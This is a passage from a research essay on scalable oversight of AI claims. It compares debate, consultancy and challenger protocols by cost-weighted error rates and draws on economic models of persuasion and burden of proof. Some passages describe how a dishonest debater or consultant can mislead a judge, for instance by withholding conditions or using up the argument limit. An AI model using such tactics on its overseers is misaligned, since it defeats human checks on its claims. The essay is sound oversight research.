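On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 134 of 417 false answers and 24 of 96 true ones. If accepting a false answer is *r* times as bad as rejecting a true one, following Haiku gives a total loss of 134*r* + 72. Accepting everything gives a loss of 417*r*, which is higher only if *r* is above 72/283, or about 0.25. Rejecting everything gives a loss of 96, which is higher only if *r* is below 24/134, or about 0.18. No value of *r* meets both conditions, so following Haiku was never the best policy. For *r* between 0.18 and 0.25, doing the opposite of what Haiku advised would have given the lowest loss, but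 only because Haiku accepted a smaller share of true answers than false ones, which could be due to chance.

The other pairs give very different ranges.

| Claimant and challenger | Questions | Following the challenger is cheapest when *r* is |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 1.25 to 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 1.6 to 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 16.2 to 36.3 |
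| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | Never |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.30 to 1.44 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right so often on GPQA that a user should have believed every answer unless accepting a false one was at least 16 times as bad as rejecting a true one. With GPT-5.5 on the harder exam, the deliberation was useful only to people for whom accepting a false answer was not much worse than rejecting a true one. A protocol that rejects by default usually appeals to people for whom it is much worse, but they would have done better to reject every answer.

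The upper limits are sensitive to small changes because they depend on a handful of accepted mistakes. If GPT-5.4-mini had accepted one more false answer, its limit would have fallen from 41.5 to 27.7. In the first GPQA run with Sonnet and Haiku, Haiku accepted 128 right answers and 24 wrong ones, which gives an upper limit of 5.3, compared with 14.4 in the other run. A user with *r* = 10 should ignore Haiku if the limit is 5.3 but follow it if the limit is 14.4.

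### When somebody else can answer

The comparison so far assumes that a rejected answer is lost, but a user may be able to ask an expert instead. Suppose the expert is always right and each question sent to the expert counts as a loss of 0.3, where rejecting a true answer again counts as a loss of 1. Sending the expert the 90 answers that Haiku did not accept gives a total loss of 27, compared with 50 for rejecting them. Accepting the other 108, as Haiku did, gives a loss of 7*r*, compared with 32.4 for sending them to the expert. Relying on Haiku's acceptances therefore makes sense only if *r* is below about 4.6.

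The user therefore loses less by doubting the claimant when an expert is available, and should trust the challenger in fewer situations than before. With three options, there are two thresholds. For a single claim with *r* = 5, the user should accept if *p* is above 94%, reject if it is below 30%, and ask the expert in between.

### Why accuracy and precision cannot be compared

The 93.5% precision in the second GPQA run and the 70.1% accuracy that Rahman and colleagues found after debates about COVID-19 measure different things. Precision leaves out every question on which the protocol did not accept an answer, while a debate judge who has to choose a side is scored on every question.

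If each of Haiku's verdicts on Sonnet's first answers counts as a yes or a no, Haiku was right about 101 true answers and 40 false ones. That is 141 of 198, an accuracy of 71.2%, which is lower than the 76.3% a user would get by accepting every answer. Haiku's precision in the same run was 93.5%.

Debate accuracy can also be converted into precision and coverage. If a model chose its own side in the COVID-19 debates and was right 90% of the time, and judges responded to it as they did in the experiment, they would accept about 63 true claims and 3 false ones out of 100. The "70% accurate" debate would then have a precision of about 95% and a coverage of 66%. A fair comparison therefore needs the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims accepted under each protocol, with the same mix of claims for both. These conversions don't show which protocol is better, because the questions,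 models and judges were different.

Those two shares also change the earlier comparison in which consultancy led debate by 79% to 70% with a model that is right 90% of the time. Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. For 100 claims, the costs are approximately:

- 10*r* for accepting every claim,
- 6.3*r* + 14.5 for following a judge after consultancy,
- 3.0*r* + 26.9 for following a judge after debate, and
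- 90 for rejecting every claim.

Debate does better than consultancy once *r* is above about 3.8. Accepting every claim does better than either when *r* is below that point, and rejecting every claim does better than either when *r* is above about 21. On these figures consultancy is never clearly the best choice, and it does about as well as debating half the claims and accepting the other half unheard. A modest change in the figures could create a range of *r* where consultancy is best.

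### A common measure for different formats

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong basis for comparing protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, where the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the model is usually truthful, OpenTrust would beat most protocols on accuracy even though it provides no oversight.

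Their alternative is the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Let *p*_T be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*_F the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model argues for that. The measure is log *p*_T − log *p*_F. If *p*_T is 0.8 and *p*_F is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

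The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate exchanges, and a gullible judge may believe the consultant in each. In a debate where identical debaters write at the same time, both exchanges produce the same transcript, and the measure is equivalent to measuring the judge's accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the score without logarithms in their experiment. It simplifies to 2(*p*_T − *p*_F), so halving a score gives the average gap between the two probabilities. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the other models were also from 2024. The task was 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. Some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge did not.

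| Format | Score | Gap in the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Debate did best, but its gap was less than 0.1 larger than the gap for a judge who heard no arguments. Consultancy did far worse than a single unquestioned argument, and the researchers suggest that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may explain part of this, because only the consultants were told that convincing the judge was their sole goal and that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct.

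This measure solves the problem of mixing honest and dishonest claims, because it doesn't depend on how often a model chooses the right answer, but it doesn't determine which default to use. Suppose one protocol accepts 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and another accepts 50% and 10%. The gap between the two acceptance rates is 0.4 for both protocols. Suppose also that half of 100 claims are true, and that accepting a false claim is *r* times as bad as rejecting a true one. The weighted error total is then 25*r* + 5 for the first protocol and 5*r* + 25 for the second, so the first is better when *r* is below 1 and the second is better when *r* is above 1.

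The cost formula has the opposite weakness, since it treats the share of false claims as fixed. If false answers do little harm, the formula may favor believing an honest model without review. A developer who trained the model under that policy would reward false answers as much as true ones, so the share of false claims could rise.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues varied the format but not the burden of proof, since their judge always reported a probability. Sedoc and colleagues varied the strictness of the challenger but kept a single claimant. To separate the effects of format and burden of proof, researchers would have to run the "not proven" test, suggested earlier for consultancy, on debates about the same claims too. If a lone claimant did as well as two debaters once the judge could reject an unproven answer, much of debate's apparent advantage would come from how the burden of proof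 was set.

### Five points and two arguments

Economists have studied the same choice as a design problem, in which a listener sets the rules and then applies them. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a debate over a claim whose truth depends on five points, each of which favours one side. The claim is true if at least three points favour the claimant. Only the debaters know which side each point favours. A debater can reveal a point in their own favour but can't lie, and the listener has time for only two points in total.

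There are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases, 16 of them with a true claim. The simplest rule lets only the claimant speak and accepts the claim if he shows any two points. It gives the wrong verdict in all 10 cases where exactly two points favour him. The listener can do better by being particular about which two:

| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant shows any two points | 10 | 0 | 10 |
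| Claimant shows two consecutive points | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Claimant shows two of points 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both sides show one point at the same time, best rule | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Claimant shows one point and the challenger replies, best rule | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The rule with two groups of points never rejects a true claim, because any three points include two from the same group. The fourth row contains halves because in ten cases the debaters choose their points at random, and each debater wins half the time.

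In the best rule, which points count as a reply depends on what the claimant has shown.

| Claimant shows | Challenger wins by showing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If a claimant holds only points 1 and 2 and shows point 1, the challenger cannot show point 2 in reply, so the listener wrongly accepts the claim. The same happens when the claimant holds only points 3 and 4. A claimant who holds points 1, 3 and 5 has a true claim but loses, because the challenger holds points 2 and 4 and can answer any of the three.

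A challenger who answers point 1 with point 3 in effect admits that point 2 is not on his side, which is why point 3 does not answer point 1 even though all five count equally. Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people reason this way. They asked 38 students which city they would cite to rebut evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, given equally good evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Half chose Manila, the nearest.

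Glazer and Rubinstein count all mistakes equally. Once one kind costs more, the best reply rule changes:

- If point 1 is the only answer to point 5, the listener accepts three false claims and rejects no true ones, at a cost of 3*r*.
- The rule in the table costs 2*r* + 1.
- If the challenger can answer each point with either of the next two, counting point 1 as the one after point 5, the listener accepts no false claims and rejects five true ones, at a cost of 5.

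The first has the lowest loss when *r* is below 1, the second when it is between 1 and 2, and the third when it is above 2. All three use the same format. As false acceptances become more serious, the best choice gives the challenger more ways to win.

The burden of proof can also reverse the ranking of formats. A listener may want a rule that people can state in ordinary words, such as that a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that this rule leads to seven wrong verdicts, compared with four if a single speaker has to show two cities from the same group. All four of the single speaker's errors are false acceptances, while the debate accepts one false claim and rejects six true ones. If a false acceptance counts *r* times as much as a false rejection, the weighted totals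 are 4*r* for the single speaker and *r* + 6 for the debate, so the single speaker is better when *r* is below 2 and the debate when it is above 2.

All these errors arise because a debater has to prove whatever he mentions. Glazer and Rubinstein note that a simple rule avoids every error if the claimant may assert points without proof. Under this rule, the claimant names three points that he says favour him, and the challenger wins by showing that one of them does not. The listener sees proof of at most one point. Doubly-efficient debate works the same way, and both depend on a challenger who knows which point is false. If the challenger missed the false point one time in five, the listener would accept about 3.2 of the 16 false claims.

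### One speaker and one check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study persuasion without an opponent, where the listener can check one fact. In their example, an applicant tells an employer how he performed in two previous jobs. She wants to hire him only if he did well in both, but she has time to call only one of his former employers.

Suppose the applicant did well in both jobs, only in the first, or only in the second, with equal probability. The two unsuitable applicants can say anything the good one can, and each will pass if the employer calls the job where he did well. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule, the probabilities of a mistake about these three applicants add up to at least 1. Rejecting everyone reaches this minimum because it always turns down the good applicant. Calling one of the two former employers at random also reaches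 it, because each unsuitable applicant gets through half the time. Since the employer can't reduce the total further, he can only choose which error to make, with a loss of 1 for rejecting everyone and *r* for calling at random.

A rival who knew the applicant's record could tell her which employer to call, and she would make no mistakes.

The standard of proof can also vary by degrees. Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the employer wants the two scores to add up to at least 1. A good rule is to hire him if he can show a score of at least *z* in one job. If hiring an unsuitable applicant is as bad as rejecting a suitable one, the best *z* is 2/3. The employer then hires an unsuitable applicant in 1/9 of all cases and rejects a suitable one in 1/18, so she is wrong in 1/6 of cases.

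If hiring an unsuitable applicant is *r* times as bad as rejecting a suitable one, the expected cost of this rule is *r*(1 − *z*)² + (2*z* − 1)²/2, which is lowest when the required score *z* is (1 + *r*)/(2 + *r*). When *r* is 3, the employer should require a score of 0.8. She then hires an unsuitable applicant in 4% of cases and rejects a suitable one in 18%.

### What silence means

The debaters in these models know everything relevant. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator has to decide how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff and cannot tell how much either party knows. According to Glazer and Rubinstein's summary, each party may or may not have learned whether the right amount is above or below various levels. Neither can fake evidence, but both can withhold it, and in one equilibrium each discloses only what helps its own side.

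If the arbitrator knew that a party had the evidence, it could infer from the party's silence that the party was hiding something. When the party may have no evidence, its silence is ambiguous, and how much it means depends on how likely the party was to have something to show. In a simplified yes-or-no case, suppose there are 100 true claims and 100 false ones. The claimant can prove 90% of the true claims, and the challenger can refute 30% of the false ones. That leaves 10 true claims and 70 false ones on which neither party produces anything, so an unsettled claim has a 12.5% chance of being true. The arbitrator should therefore rule against the claimant by default, unless rejecting a true claim is more than seven times as bad as accepting a false one.

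If the two percentages are swapped, 70 true claims and 10 false ones remain. The default should then go against the challenger unless *r* is above 7. In this example, the burden belongs with the party that would probably have had evidence if it were right.

A model can easily support a claim that a timetable has no conflicts by supplying the relevant entries, so failing to supply them is strong evidence against the claim. If the claim is that code works on every list, a general proof may be hard to write, but a capable opponent can often find a counterexample if one exists. The opponent's failure to produce one is therefore good evidence for the code. When an argument is obfuscated, neither side's silence is strong evidence, so the verdict has to depend on how common false claims are and how much harm each kind of error would do.

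### When the debaters run out of arguments

A limit on the number of arguments can unintentionally shift the burden of proof. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyses a model in which the answer depends on features of the world and each debater can reveal *N* of them. If the answer depends on at most *N* features, an honest debater can reveal them all, and the truth wins. If it depends on even one more, the judge's conclusion can be as wrong as possible.

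Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true only if five conditions hold, each with probability 1/2, and each debater can reveal three features. The claim is true, and the honest debater shows that three of the conditions hold. The judge calculates a 1/4 probability that the other two both hold, and so sides against the claim. The dishonest debater only had to avoid mentioning those two conditions, for example by revealing irrelevant facts.

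The judge in this model treats each revealed feature as if the debater had chosen it at random. A judge who knew that both debaters could see all five conditions would ask why the opponent had not shown one that failed. Giving the opponent the burden of naming a failed condition would settle the case correctly, however many conditions there were, but the judge would accept a false claim if the opponent couldn't find a failed condition.

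For other questions, partial evidence is useless. If the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of conditions hold, the judge remains at 50% until all of them are known. Until then, the outcome depends entirely on the default, and the user should accept only if *r* is below 1. A dishonest debater can also use up the limit by raising objections that take several arguments to answer, so that a debate long enough for the original question becomes too short for the honest side.

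The paper suggests checking how much the outcome depends on who speaks last, as a warning sign. If the judge's final estimate could differ by *d* when the debaters swap places, the debate's possible error is at least *d*/2. The judge should therefore not trust the verdict when *d* is large. A small *d* does not make the verdict safe, however, because in the example with five conditions the judge ends with an estimate of 1/4 whoever speaks last, even though the claim is true.
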